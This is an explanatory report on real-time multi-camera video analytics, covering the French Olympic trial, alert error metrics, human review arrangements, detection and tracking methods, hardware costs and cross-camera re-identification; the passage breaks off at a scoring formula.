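# Real-Time Multi-Camera Video Analytics and the Human Supervision of Its Alerts and Actions

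## What these systems do and where they are used

Real-time multi-camera video analytics is software that analyzes live video from many cameras at once and reports when it shows something users have set the software to find, such as a person on a railway track or a crowd that has grown too dense. Railways, police forces, local governments, shops and households use it. The software usually sends a short message to someone in a control room, but in some installations the message goes to another machine, which plays a warning or locks a door.

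A case from the Gare du Nord in Paris shows how these alerts are usually handled. During France's trial of video analytics software around the 2024 Olympic Games, a person got onto the tracks in the part of the station that Eurostar trains use, and the software reported an intrusion. A video operator at SNCF, the national railway, received the alert, found the person on camera and notified the station's security staff. The national police stopped the person further on. The official evaluation of the trial, the Comité d’évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025), records this case and a similar one, in which somebody walked into a closed tunnel and an operator, prompted by an alert, saw it live and called the railway's own security service. The written report of that offence names the operator but not the software, because a human made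 the observation, although without the alert the operator might well have been looking at another camera. Cases that ended in an arrest or a fine were very rare.

### The parts of an installation

Each camera sends a continuous sequence of images, called a video stream, over a network to servers. The servers store the images and run the video management system, the software that control-room staff use at their workstations to choose which cameras to view. All of this is in place before analytics are added, and much of it can stay unchanged. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, has more than 14,000 cameras and added none for the trial.

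The analytics run either in the camera or on a server that receives its stream. RATP bought three servers and ran at most 300 streams through them at a time. SNCF also analysed at most 300 streams at a time, out of 11,000 station cameras in the Paris region, partly because it paid for a licence per camera and partly because staff have to set up each camera separately. During this setup, called calibration, they draw the zones to watch in the image, choose the events to look for and set the thresholds, meaning the score or measured value above which the system reports something.

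A detection is the software's estimate that an object of a given kind, such as a person, is at a given place in one image, along with a confidence score. A track is a series of detections that the software treats as the same person or object over time. An event is a situation the system is set to find, such as a person inside a forbidden zone. An alert is a message that reports an event to a person or another system.

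An alert can give the operator little information. At SNCF, alerts gave the camera, date, time and type of event, but nothing in the image showed what had triggered them. The operator had to work that out, often by checking neighbouring cameras that had no analytics. The reviewer is the person who checks an alert and decides what follows. The deployer, here SNCF, is the organisation that runs the system and chooses where to use it. The provider, here Wintics, is the company that builds and trains the software.

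Munsif, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi Camera Connected Vision System with Multi View Analytics*, a survey of the research, explain that a system with one camera often loses a person who passes behind an obstacle, or when the angle or light changes, and that combining it with a second view can fill the gap. Where the views do not overlap, the system needs re-identification, which means matching a person or vehicle filmed by one camera to the same one filmed by another, usually by appearance and without a name. Not every multi-camera installation does this. In the French trial, operators did any tracking from camera to camera by eye.

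### Counting the errors

An alert can be right or wrong, and so can silence. A true positive is an alert for a real event and a false positive an alert without one. A false negative is a real event that produced no alert, and a true negative is silence when nothing happened. Three ratios come out of these four counts:

- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct: true positives divided by all alerts.
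- Recall is the share of real events that produce an alert: true positives divided by all real events.
- The false-positive rate is the share of cases without a real event in which the system reports one: false positives divided by all such cases.

Recall, false-positive rate and precision can differ widely for the same system. In an invented example, a camera films a track for a week (10,080 minutes). Somebody is on the track in 10 of those minutes, and the system gives an alert in 8 of them. It also gives an alert in 100 of the 10,070 minutes when the track is empty. Although recall is 80 per cent and the false-positive rate is only about 1 per cent, precision is 8 out of 108, or about 7 per cent, so the reviewer finds nobody on the track in about thirteen of every fourteen alerts.

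For continuous video, the false-positive rate also depends on what someone decides to count as one case. If the same week is divided into ten-second pieces, the same hundred false alerts come to less than 0.2 per cent, but the reviewer still has to deal with all of them. Precision needs only a list of alerts and a verdict on each, which may be why deployers tend to report it. The wording can still mislead, as when SNCF and RATP gave a percentage of "false positives" and meant the share of alerts that were wrong, which is one minus precision. Recall is the hardest to obtain because people have to search the footage for what the system missed, and the Comité d'évaluation found that deployers seldom had the means to do this.

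### Why deployers automate

The main reason for using these systems is that there are far more cameras than people to watch them. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras, 50,000 of them on trains, and a few dozen video operators. The CNCDH's *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), an opinion from France's national human rights commission, cites an estimate of 90,000 surveillance cameras in the country (a figure that can hardly include SNCF's) and an official count of 903 municipal control centres in 2019. The commission criticises the technology but accepts that there are far more images than people can view.

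Aulnay-sous-Bois, a town of 86,000 near Paris, has the same problem. An AFP report of June 2026, carried by Boursorama, describes a control room with a wall of screens nearly 12 metres long, 550 cameras and 23 staff who work in shifts around the clock. If each works 35 hours of the week's 168, about five are on duty at any moment, with roughly 115 cameras each. The real number of cameras per person is probably higher, because this estimate, calculated from AFP's figures, ignores holidays, sickness and breaks. The mayor, Bruno Beschizza, would like 800 cameras, which would mean about 167 each with the same staff.

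Operators in such a room are good at looking closely once somebody knows where to look. AFP describes one zooming in with a joystick until the number plate of a badly parked car fills the screen. *Vidéo-surveillance, trois voleurs arrêtés* (Karkides, 2026), a short item on a volunteer-run local blog, describes how staff in the same room picked out three people after the theft of a battery pack in September 2026 and followed them live on the cameras. The three had boarded a bus by the time the municipal police stopped them. Operators can do all this without analytics. The software is meant to help at an earlier stage, when something happens on one of the hundred-odd cameras that nobody has on screen.

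Aulnay used analytics from 2021 to 2023. Mayor Beschizza argued for it mainly as a way to tackle fly-tipping, which he says costs more than €600,000 a year to clear. He had to stop when a new law limited the technique to sites linked to the Games and the town was not selected. It is unclear whether the software was worthwhile. Beschizza concedes that there were no scientific studies and that his own impression is partial. Oussouf Siby, an opposition councillor, has spent three years asking for an independent evaluation and has also asked, without success, for a copy of the contract.

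Speed is a separate motive, and perhaps the stronger one for railways. SNCF sets up a security perimeter around some 14,000 abandoned objects a year. RATP hopes that if a reviewer can look at a bag soon after its owner leaves it, staff may find the owner before anyone has to close part of a station or call a dog team. When something damaged a fibre-optic cable near the Château de Vincennes three nights running, the Paris police considered using the software to detect when anyone came near it. The law did not cover that use and the paperwork would have taken too long, so people went through the camera images instead and found that a stone marten had caused the damage.

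### Situations, identities and counts

Systems with the same cameras and similar software can produce quite different outputs, and the kind of output largely determines how much it reveals about the people on camera.

In the Gare du Nord case, the system reports a situation (somebody is where nobody should be) without needing to know who the person is. SNCF and RATP used this kind of detection for intrusions, crowding, sudden crowd movements and abandoned objects. The French company Veesion sells shops software that reports suspicious gestures. CNIL, the French data-protection authority, considers the software in breach of data-protection rules. A doorbell camera that alerts the householder's phone when a person comes up the path also reports a situation, as long as it reports only "a person".

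An identity is a claim about which person or vehicle appears in the video. The usual tool for identification is a watchlist, a list of faces or number plates that triggers an alert when one of them passes a camera. In France, the documented police examples involve recordings, not live streams. CNIL learned of one criminal investigation in which the police had used the face-recognition function of BriefCam, a program for searching video. Montecarlonews' *Cannes sperimenta l’intelligenza artificiale per velocizzare le indagini video* (2026) describes a test planned in Cannes for January 2026, in which operators would search up to 400 hours of recordings by typing a vehicle type or colour, an item of clothing or a number plate. Only the plate yields an identity in the strict sense, because the other descriptions can match many people or vehicles.

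Moving from recorded to live video seems to be more a legal matter than a technical one, if the people involved are right. *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, 2026), an investigation into software that Toulouse tried out, quotes the claim that the technology is ready to use a photograph of a wanted person to report in real time when that person passes a street camera, should the law ever allow it. This claim is not a test result, but there is demand for the capability. Beschizza told AFP that he would not be shocked if cameras around schools could recognise people with a final conviction for paedophilia.

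Counts and measurements describe a place in numbers. According to a CNCDH note, the French government authorised SNCF and RATP during the pandemic to use their cameras to estimate the percentage of passengers wearing masks. Staff don't have to be sent anywhere in response to such a figure. Shops count the people who enter in a similar way. In transport, measuring crowd density can help staff find a broken ticket machine or an obstacle in a corridor.

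A count triggers an alert when it passes a threshold that someone has set. One setting in the French trial triggered an alert when more than ten people were in the zone at a density of more than five per square metre. The CNCDH singled out crowd density because it depends on such a threshold, and asked what threshold users would choose. The question is fair, since nothing in the image determines what the threshold should be.

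### Who decides, and when

Deployers also differ in how much they let the system do. In an information-only arrangement, the output appears on a screen with no action tied to it, as when a station manager's display shows a passenger count.

In review before action, often called human in the loop, a person must approve any action before it is taken. RATP used two stages. Reviewers in a separate room checked each alert, and if they thought it was real or possibly real, they called the security control room to report the type of event and the camera. The control room then decided whether to send anyone.

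Under monitoring with power to stop, often called human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can halt or reverse its actions. Examples would be a loudspeaker that warns a trespasser as soon as the software reports an intrusion, or a door that locks itself.

If the person is busy, absent or asleep, the action does not happen under review before action, but it goes ahead under monitoring with power to stop. The software can be identical in both, so a product description alone does not show which arrangement a deployer has. Deployers can also change arrangements. William Roizes, who heads the municipal police in Aulnay, told AFP that in ten years there may no longer necessarily be people behind the cameras. Siby, the opposition councillor, thinks a town needs both cameras and people on the ground.

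The Olympic trial was among the more cautious uses because French law allowed the software only to draw attention to an event, and no individual decision or prosecution could rest on its output alone. The Paris police headquarters, which liked the software, said its benefit was that it points officers to the cameras that need watching. With 115 cameras to a person, choosing which ones to watch is already a large share of the decision. Operators look at the events the software reports, but they will see an event it misses only if one of them happens to have that camera on screen.

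The CNCDH doubts that the reviewer stays in charge even of the alerts, because people tend to follow a computer's recommendations and because the system records every alert, which makes it tempting to send a team just in case. According to the Comité d'évaluation, RATP's reviewers received 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympic Games and forwarded 14 of them, although the stations had so many staff at the time that there was often no need to send anyone. This gives little support to the fear that reviewers approve every alert, at least under those conditions.

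The steering of attention is harder to dismiss, because much of it happens before the first alert. SNCF could analyse 300 streams in a network of 11,000 station cameras, and somebody chose the streams, selected the events to detect and drew the zones. The CNCDH gives the example of an operator who sets the software to look for a particular type of vehicle and so singles out, perhaps unintentionally, the part of the population that drives it. Even a reviewer who judges every alert carefully will then see only those drivers.

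## How live video is turned into detected events

Software that analyzes video from one camera decodes it, finds objects in individual frames, links those objects over time, and then applies a rule to the result. Each step receives only the previous step's output, so a person the detector misses cannot trigger a rule.

### Finding objects in one image

Cameras compress video before sending it, and most frames (single images) in the compressed stream record only what differs from other frames. A server has to rebuild complete images before a detector can use them, and it usually analyses only some of them. Intel's *How It Works* describes a sample program for live video alerts that saves work by taking in every frame but doing the compute-heavy part of the decoding only for those it will analyse.

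Sometimes the hardware determines the sampling rate. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, ran five kinds of recognition at once on a laptop's graphics processor: faces, number plates, fire, weapons and violent actions. Their test video had 30 frames a second, but the system analysed only about 10 of them and skipped the rest, so the camera's frame rate would have overstated how much video the system analysed.

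A detector is a neural network trained on images in which people have drawn boxes around objects. For each new frame, it returns a list of detections, each with a box and a score between 0 and 1. The software then drops detections that score below a threshold. The default is 0.5 in an NVIDIA component that applies rules to detections, according to its manual, *Behavior Analytics*. Dumitru and Spînu chose 0.40 for fire and 0.55 for smoke, because clouds, steam and grey surfaces can look like smoke. Detections that score 0.5 may be right more or less than half the time, and finding out how often requires comparing them with what was really there.

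Many detectors return several boxes for one person. To remove the extras, the software measures how far two boxes A and B overlap, using a ratio called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area shared by A and B ÷ total area covered by A and B together

The software keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every box of the same type that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. It measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so their IoU is 0.67.

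With a limit of 0.5, it would treat those two boxes as one person. That is usually right but wrong if one person is standing half behind another, so this step tends to lose people in dense crowds. Some newer detectors, such as YOLOv10, learn to return one box per object and skip this step.

### Linking detections into a track

To build a track, the software predicts where each known object will be in the next analysed frame, commonly by assuming that the object keeps its current speed and direction. It then compares the predicted boxes with the new detections and pairs those that overlap most. If a detection matches no existing track, the software starts a new one. It keeps unmatched tracks open for a while in case the object reappears.

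The prediction matters more when frames are further apart. Suppose a person's box is 60 pixels wide and moves 120 pixels a second. At 10 frames a second, it moves 12 pixels between frames, and the old and new boxes overlap with an IoU of 0.67. At 2 frames a second, it moves 60 pixels, and the boxes do not overlap. With a good prediction, the tracker can still match the person to the existing track if they walk steadily, but it may start a new track if they stop or turn.

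NVIDIA's tracking component deletes its record of an object after 10 seconds without a detection and opens a new one if the object returns. Some systems do not track objects at all. The one in *City Sentinel* (Shabir, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) examines each frame separately, so a person who leaves the scene and comes back counts as a new event. Matching a person across cameras is a different problem, because there is no predicted position to compare with the new detection.

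Linking frames also gives the software several chances to get something right. Dumitru and Spînu's software read each number plate repeatedly and combined the readings by vote, giving more weight to confident ones. In 33 clips, voting raised the number of plates read without a mistake from 22 to 27. The software misread most of the remaining plates in almost every frame, an error that voting cannot correct.

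The same idea reduces false alarms. If a detector wrongly reports fire in 1 per cent of frames, a camera analysed at 10 frames a second will produce 8,640 false detections a day. Three in a row would happen less than once a day if the errors were independent, but they are not, because a reflection that looks like a flame in one frame still looks like one a tenth of a second later.

Waiting for several frames before raising an alarm can still prevent many false alarms. Dumitru and Spînu tested their system on 49 clips from FIRESENSE, a public collection of fire and smoke videos. When one frame was enough for an alarm, the system caught all 24 clips with fire or smoke, but it also gave an alarm in 13 of the 25 harmless ones. With filters for size and colour, and a requirement that the detection last for several frames, it gave 1 false alarm and missed 1 fire. Twenty-five harmless clips are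 little evidence of how the system would perform on a camera that runs all night.

The filters delay the alarm. In a separate test, it came 1.9 seconds after a fire appeared and 3.2 seconds after a weapon did. The filters also reject many real fires in single images, cutting the share detected in a set of still pictures from 90 to 54 per cent. A fire burns long enough to give the system many more chances to detect it, but a knife may be visible for only half a second.

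### Rules for intrusion, loitering and crowding

Once the software has tracks, a rule can be very simple. For intrusion, someone draws a polygon Z on the camera image. The software reduces each box to the middle of its bottom edge, roughly where a person's feet touch the ground:

Intrusion: the bottom-centre point of a track lies inside Z for n analysed frames in a row.

Frigate, an open-source video recorder used mainly in homes, sets n to 3 by default, according to its manual page *Zones*. NVIDIA's component instead requires the violation to last one second. Products also differ on what counts as being inside the zone. Visiotech's *VCA Area Intrusion Detection configuration concepts from a SAFIRE video recorder* describes a rule that triggers when a minimum share of the target's area, for instance 20 per cent, is inside the zone. Someone who leans far out over a platform edge with both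 feet behind the line could trigger this rule but not the rule based on feet. If a low wall hides the person's legs, the bottom of the box is at the wall, so the feet rule may test a point well away from where the person is standing.

Loitering adds a clock:

Loitering: current time − time at which the track entered Z > T.

Roboflow, a maker of computer-vision software, uses this subtraction for its time-in-zone function, and Axis, a camera maker, lists loitering as an event of the same kind on its *Object in area* product page. What counts as loitering depends mostly on the time limit T. Frigate's example sets a limit of four seconds for a pavement zone, so someone who stops to check a phone could be counted as loitering.

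The system times each track rather than each person. If T is three minutes and the track breaks every two, the clock keeps restarting, and a person can stand in the zone all afternoon without an alert. If two people's tracks get swapped, one person can inherit the other's time and trigger an alert too early.

For crowding, the software counts the people whose feet are in the zone and divides by its area on the ground:

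Crowding: number of tracks in Z ÷ area of Z in square metres > D.

The area has to be measured in square metres, and a square metre far from the camera takes up fewer pixels than one close by. Someone therefore marks points in the image whose real positions on the ground are known, and the software uses them to convert pixels into metres. Simpler products leave out the area. NVIDIA's sample configuration, for example, registers an event when more than three people are anywhere in view for one second.

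Under the French trial's limit of five people per square metre, a zone of 20 square metres triggers an alert only when the system counts more than 100 people. Suppose the zone holds 120 people, or six per square metre, and the detector misses a third of them because people block one another from the camera's view. It counts 80, or four per square metre, and there is no alert. The error grows as the crowd gets denser, which is when the alert would be most useful. For this reason, some crowd software estimates density directly from the image instead of drawing a box around each person.

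### Anomaly detection

All these rules require someone to name the event in advance. Anomaly detection instead learns what is usual for a scene and flags departures from it. In one common design, a network trains on ordinary footage until it can predict the next frame well. Its prediction error is the anomaly score, which rises when a person runs along an empty platform because running is harder to predict than standing still.

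This can detect events that nobody thought of, but it measures how unusual an event is, not how dangerous it is. A street market on a normally quiet square may score higher than a pickpocket who behaves like everyone else. What is usual also changes with the season and the timetable, so a model trained in summer may perform poorly when it first snows.

The label "anomaly" can also be misleading. NVIDIA's manual has a group of settings with that name, and many of them are fixed rules with thresholds, such as those for a lack of movement for 120 seconds, unexpected stops, and speeding. None of these rules requires the system to learn what is normal at a particular place.

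Test results can cause a similar mix-up. UCF-Crime is a set of real surveillance videos published in 2018 for anomaly detection research. Dumitru and Spînu tested their system on 150 of its clips, 50 each of ordinary scenes, fights and vandalism. The system raised the right alarm for 82 per cent of the fights and 78 per cent of the vandalism, and gave no alarm on the ordinary clips. But the network had been trained on labelled examples of fights and vandalism, so the results show how well it recognises those two categories, not whether it would notice a third. And with only 50 ordinary clips, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

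Researchers usually report anomaly detection performance as the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on how rare abnormal frames are.

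If a detector has an area under the ROC curve of 0.95, and the scores of normal and abnormal minutes form two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80 per cent of abnormal minutes will also flag about 7 per cent of normal ones. A day has 1,440 minutes, so a quiet camera gives about 100 false alerts a day, and 300 cameras give about 30,000. If the deployer raises the threshold until each camera gives one false alert a day, recall falls to about 19 per cent. Control rooms can use only the far left of the ROC curve, where false positives are very rare, but the area averages over the whole curve.

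### Events described in words

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. The user describes the event in words instead of drawing a zone or collecting training pictures. NVIDIA's *Real-Time Alert Workflow* gives the example of telling the system to watch a warehouse camera for anyone without a safety vest.

Intel's sample program sends the model the latest frame from a camera at set intervals, with a yes-or-no question such as whether fire or smoke is visible. The program can be set to take further action after, for example, three yes answers in a row, and a waiting period stops it from repeating the same alert. According to Intel's *Release Notes* (2026), the first version, from April 2026, monitored one camera for up to four events.

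A single frame is often not enough to identify an event. Dumitru and Spînu point out that the same image can come from a hug or a fight, depending on the movement. NVIDIA's version therefore collects 80 frames over ten seconds before querying the model. It shrinks each frame to 448 by 448 pixels, about a tenth of the pixels in a full high-definition image, so a small or distant object can lose most of its detail.

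The wording of the question matters too. Intel's *Live Video Alert Agent* suggests "Is anyone wearing a safety vest?" as a question that could trigger a notification. If only one of five workers on a site is wearing a vest, the correct answer is yes. A supervisor who wants to find the other four has to ask whether anyone is without a vest. Software can also record a correct answer wrongly. NVIDIA lists a known issue in which its software can record a valid rejection as a failed check, because the part that reads the model's answers accepts only a few exact forms.

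Collecting frames before analysing them makes these systems slow. NVIDIA's *RTVI-VLM Performance* reports the company's own test of a yes-or-no alert, in which one H100 (a data-centre graphics processor) handled up to 51 streams. At that load, the answer came on average 3.6 seconds after each ten-second piece of video ended, so an event at the start of a piece would be reported about 13.6 seconds after it happened. When the model wrote a short description instead of yes or no, the processor handled only 33 streams.

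Home cameras already send such descriptions to many households, and some are wrong. *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times in May 2026, describes false alerts sent to Kristi Buckley in Houston. She was at work when her Wyze camera sent an alert that her neighbour's house was on fire. She played the video and found that the supposed flames were the brake lights of the neighbour's car. The camera repeated the false fire alert, and later sent a tornado warning because of a funnel-shaped reflection in her window.

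Other owners' cameras mistook a raccoon for a bear, and the reflection of an owner's niece in a glass door for an intruder. Another described a woman sweeping up in brown clothes as a brown bear. Wyze says its descriptions are usually accurate and are improving with users' feedback. The story gives no error rate, and people are more likely to tell a reporter about a tornado alert than about a correctly identified parcel.

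The brake-light error still shows a weakness that a plain detector lacks. A detector trained on cars and people would probably have reported a car. The language model also supplied an explanation, and Buckley went into the hallway because of it. Waiting for several yeses in a row would not reliably have helped, because brake lights can stay on for many frames. The reflected niece is a different kind of error, because an ordinary person detector might well have put a box around her too.

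Many systems first run a detector that needs less computing power, and call the language model only when the detector finds something that meets a rule. According to NVIDIA's *Alert Verification*, this takes less graphics-processor capacity than running the language model continuously. Mandal, Patra and Mahant (2026), in *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning*, built a small version that detects guns, knives and blunt weapons and sends about five seconds of stored frames to the language model after a detection. They measured only the detector, which found 76 per cent of the objects in its test images. The language model may reject some of the detector's false detections, but it never receives the scenes in which the detector found nothing.

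This saves more work in quieter scenes. NVIDIA's *Performance Benchmarks* describes a test in which the video had six ten-second events every minute, leaving no quiet time. One RTX Pro graphics processor handled nine streams and finished 95 per cent of its checks within 5.9 seconds. A small DGX Spark computer handled two streams and finished 95 per cent of its checks within 22.7 seconds. NVIDIA warns that if alerts arrive faster than the model can check them, the backlog and the delay can grow drastically.

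### What 300 cameras cost to analyse

SNCF and RATP each analysed up to 300 streams at once. At 10 frames a second, that is 3,000 images a second. NVIDIA's *RT-CV Performance* lists how many high-definition streams one processor can handle at 30 frames a second with detection and tracking, and recommends keeping 10 to 15 per cent in reserve. The table converts its H100 figures into images per second and shows how many processors 300 streams would need with 15 per cent in reserve.

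| Detector | Images a second on one H100 | H100s needed at 10 frames a second | H100s needed at 2 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR, light version | 1,500 | 3 | 1 |
| RT-DETR, heavier version | 330 | 11 | 3 |
| Grounding DINO, which finds objects named in words | 180 | 20 | 4 |

These rough figures assume that a processor that handles 50 streams at 30 frames a second could handle 150 at 10, although receiving and decoding three times as many streams is extra work.

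On the same basis, a vision-language model with one yes-or-no question per camera needs seven H100s. That is more than the light detector needs but far fewer than Grounding DINO needs at 10 frames a second, so the detector does not always need less hardware than the language model. The comparison somewhat favors the language model, which processes much smaller images, answers only once every ten seconds and does not locate the object in the image.

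Sampling at 2 frames a second reduces the 3,000 images to 600, which cuts detection work by 80 per cent. This loses almost nothing for an abandoned bag or a person who loiters for minutes, but it can miss short events. Someone who runs at 5 metres a second across a zone 3 metres wide is inside it for 0.6 seconds. The software gets about six images of the runner in the zone at 10 frames a second but only one or two at 2 frames a second, which is too few to trigger a rule that needs three in a row.

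The deployer can lower the requirement to one frame, as Frigate suggests for cars that turn quickly into a driveway, but then one incorrect bounding box is enough to trigger an alert. Recognising actions requires more frames. Dumitru and Spînu's network for detecting fights and vandalism takes 32 frames from a two-second window, whereas sampling at 2 frames a second would supply only four.

### In the camera, on site or in the cloud

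The computation can run in the camera, on a server at the site or in a distant data centre. For most events, sending the video elsewhere adds little to the total delay. A cloud connection typically adds a fraction of a second, while Dumitru and Spînu's system waited about three seconds for a weapon detection to repeat, and NVIDIA's language model needs ten seconds of video before it starts. Congestion is a bigger problem because it makes the connection's delay unpredictable.

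The bigger difference is in how much data must be sent. If a compressed stream takes 4 megabits a second (plausible for high definition, though it varies a lot), 300 streams send 1.2 gigabits a second to the cloud continuously. An on-site server needs the same capacity, but only on the local network. A camera that does its own analysis can send just a short message when something happens, and images of passers-by need not leave the camera unless the deployer also records them.

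Cameras and small computers can process less video. A later edition of NVIDIA's *RT-CV Performance* reports that the Jetson Orin NX 8 GB, a small computer for use near cameras, processes only 21 to 24 frames a second from a single stream, even with the light detector. NVIDIA suggests detecting objects in every other frame and using the tracker to fill in the rest. Detection is much slower without a graphics processor. In Shabir and colleagues' system, one pass of the detector took 12 milliseconds on a graphics card and 480 on an ordinary processor, or about two frames a second for a single camera.

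If a camera that does its own analysis breaks down, the deployer loses only that view, whereas the failure of an on-site server stops analysis of every stream assigned to it. RATP had three servers for up to 300 streams, so with an even split and no spare capacity, one failure would have stopped analysis of about 100. With cloud processing, a broken internet connection can stop all analysis, even though the cameras still work and operators on site can still see the pictures.

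When a camera's connection drops, Intel's program tries to reconnect after 2 seconds and then waits longer between attempts, up to 30 seconds. Until the connection returns, the camera produces no alerts, just as it would if nothing were happening, so operators need a separate indication that the stream is down.

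## How a person or vehicle is followed from camera to camera

A track within one camera ends when the person leaves the picture. To continue it on another camera, the software has to work out which person there is the same one. If both cameras film the same piece of floor, it can compare positions. Otherwise it has to rely on appearance and timing.

Suppose station staff find an abandoned bag and want to follow its owner past six cameras, from the main hall to a platform. That takes five handovers from one camera to the next.

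### Cameras that film the same floor

A homography is a formula that converts a point in a camera's image into a position on a floor plan. For the pixel in column u and row v:

X = (a·u + b·v + c) ÷ (g·u + h·v + k)

Y = (d·u + e·v + f) ÷ (g·u + h·v + k)

X and Y are coordinates on the plan in metres, and the other letters are nine fixed numbers for that camera. Multiplying all nine by the same factor doesn't change X or Y, which leaves eight unknowns. Each floor point with a known position gives two equations, so four marked points are enough if no three of them lie on a line. The division accounts for perspective. Towards the horizon the divisor approaches zero, so one pixel can cover metres of floor.

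If one camera locates a person's feet at (12.1, 4.0) metres and another locates a person's feet at (12.4, 4.3), the positions are 42 centimetres apart and probably belong to the same person. While both cameras see that person, the second can keep the identity that the first assigned. *Syn2RealTrack* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes a warehouse system that works this way and keeps a person's identity as long as at least one camera is still tracking them.

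The formula holds only for points on a flat floor. If a camera is 4 metres up and a trolley hides the lowest half metre of a person standing 10 metres away, her box ends at about knee height. The line of sight through that point meets the floor 11.4 metres from the camera (10 × 4 ÷ 3.5), so the formula places her 1.4 metres too far away, which in a queue is enough to confuse her with someone else. The same error occurs if she stands on a step half a metre high.

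The camera also has to stay still, because the nine numbers become wrong if an operator turns it or zooms in. The cameras' clocks have to agree too, because a half-second difference shifts the calculated position of someone walking at 1.5 metres a second by 75 centimetres. *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* (2026) reports that WILDTRACK, a set of real outdoor footage, has small calibration and synchronisation faults, among other problems, that can cause errors in both positions and identities.

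Wide-angle lenses cause another error because they bend straight lines, while a homography keeps them straight. The calibration data that Tran and colleagues received didn't include this distortion, so they used a neural network to estimate it from the images. They also locate people by their ankles instead of the bottom of the bounding box. If the ankles are hidden, the software extends the line from hip to knee down to the floor. It never merges two detections from the same camera, because one person can't appear twice in the same picture except in a reflection.

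Some newer systems combine the views earlier. A single network takes every camera's images and calibration and returns one three-dimensional box per object. *Online Multi-Camera 3D Tracking via ID Prediction over Recurrent Sparse Queries* (Shrestha, Nakayama and Scott, 2026) builds on one such detector, NVIDIA's Sparse4D.

### Cameras with a gap between them

Where camera views do not overlap, the software turns each track into an appearance vector, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from pictures of the person. Training moves the vectors of one person closer together and those of different people further apart. In *Detection Is Not the Finish Line*, Naeem, Katwal and colleagues (2026) use 512 numbers per person and trained their network on 290,592 pictures of 621 simulated people. Their system drops the tenth of a track's vectors that are least similar to the track's average,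 then averages the rest.

The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With only two numbers per vector, for example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. Naeem and colleagues link two tracks only if their similarity is at least 0.65, a threshold they chose because it worked well on their validation scenes. A similarity of 0.65 does not mean there is a 65 per cent chance that both tracks show the same person.

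Hidden body parts can distort the comparison. If a counter hides someone's legs, part of the person's vector may describe the counter. Tran and colleagues therefore divide the body into six parts and compare only those visible in both views.

The software then excludes matches that would require someone to move impossibly fast. Naeem and colleagues use this limit:

distance ≤ 2 metres + 2 metres per second × time between sightings

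If the system assumes that a person needs at least 29 seconds to travel between two cameras 60 metres apart, it will not link the two sightings of someone who runs for a train at 4 metres a second and takes only 15. This limit also excludes fewer people as time passes. After five minutes it allows a distance of 602 metres, which rules out hardly anyone in a station.

Another rule, which needs no speed limit, is that two tracks in different places at the same moment belong to different people. In the validation scenes that Naeem and colleagues used, this rule rejected 606 pairs that looked similar enough to link, while the travel limit rejected only 52. Removing the travel limit barely changed the score, but it may matter more in a street network, where people are out of view much of the time and are less often visible at the same moment.

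The last step is to choose among the remaining matches. Suppose Anna and Bea leave one camera, and two people, P and Q, appear on the next:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Bea | 0.76 | 0.40 |

If the software takes the best pair first, it links Anna to P and leaves Bea with Q, for a total of 1.20. Linking Anna to Q and Bea to P gives 1.54. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the best total even for large groups. The software must also be able to leave people unmatched, because Bea may have gone into a shop and Q may have just come in from the street.

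Vehicles go through the same steps. Roads limit their possible routes and travel times, which makes them easier to follow, but two white vans of the same model can look identical unless the camera can read their plates.

### Plates and faces

An appearance vector can only link one sighting to another (whether it counts as biometric data is a legal question). It depends heavily on clothing, so it becomes less useful when someone takes off a coat and may be useless the next day.

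A number plate or a face can link a sighting to a stored identity, such as an entry in a vehicle register or on a watchlist. One reading of the plate is enough, even days later and in another town, so the software does not need to have followed the car. Face recognition usually compares vectors too, but its networks learn features that stay much the same when people change clothes.

The stored record also makes some errors persist. A mistaken match based on appearance affects one route, but a plate on a watchlist can trigger an alert at every camera the car passes, whether or not it belongs there. One vehicle in Oakland set off repeated alerts.

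### How small errors add up

If each handover is right 90 per cent of the time and errors are independent, all five handovers to the platform are right 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). For the whole route to be right 90 per cent of the time, each handover would have to be right about 98 per cent of the time.

The errors are probably not independent. A person in a black coat at rush hour is harder to match on every camera than a person in a yellow raincoat. Suppose handovers are right 99 per cent of the time for half the passengers and 81 per cent for the rest. The average is still 90 per cent, and about 65 per cent of all five-handover routes are right, but only 35 per cent are right for the passengers who are hard to match.

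Searching a larger crowd produces more false matches. If a false match occurs once in 1,000 comparisons, a search among 5,000 people returns about five wrong candidates. Even if the software finds the bag's owner, she is one of about six candidates. A travel limit reduces the number of comparisons. If only 200 people could have reached the camera in time, the expected number of wrong candidates falls to 0.2.

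A watchlist has the opposite effect, because the software compares every passer-by with every entry. With 5,000 passers-by and 100 entries, it makes 500,000 comparisons and, at the same error rate, about 500 false matches. A live watchlist therefore needs a far lower error rate than a search for one person.

### Scoring a route

An older family of measures, including MOTA, understates errors between cameras, according to *Multi-Target Tracking in Multiple Non-Overlapping Cameras using Constrained Dominant Sets* (2017). Researchers now mostly use two other measures.

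IDF1 pairs each real person with at most one software identity for the whole recording, choosing the pairs that overlap most. *MOTChallenge* (2020) gives the formula:

IDF1 = 2·IDTP ÷ (2·IDTP + IDFP + IDFN)

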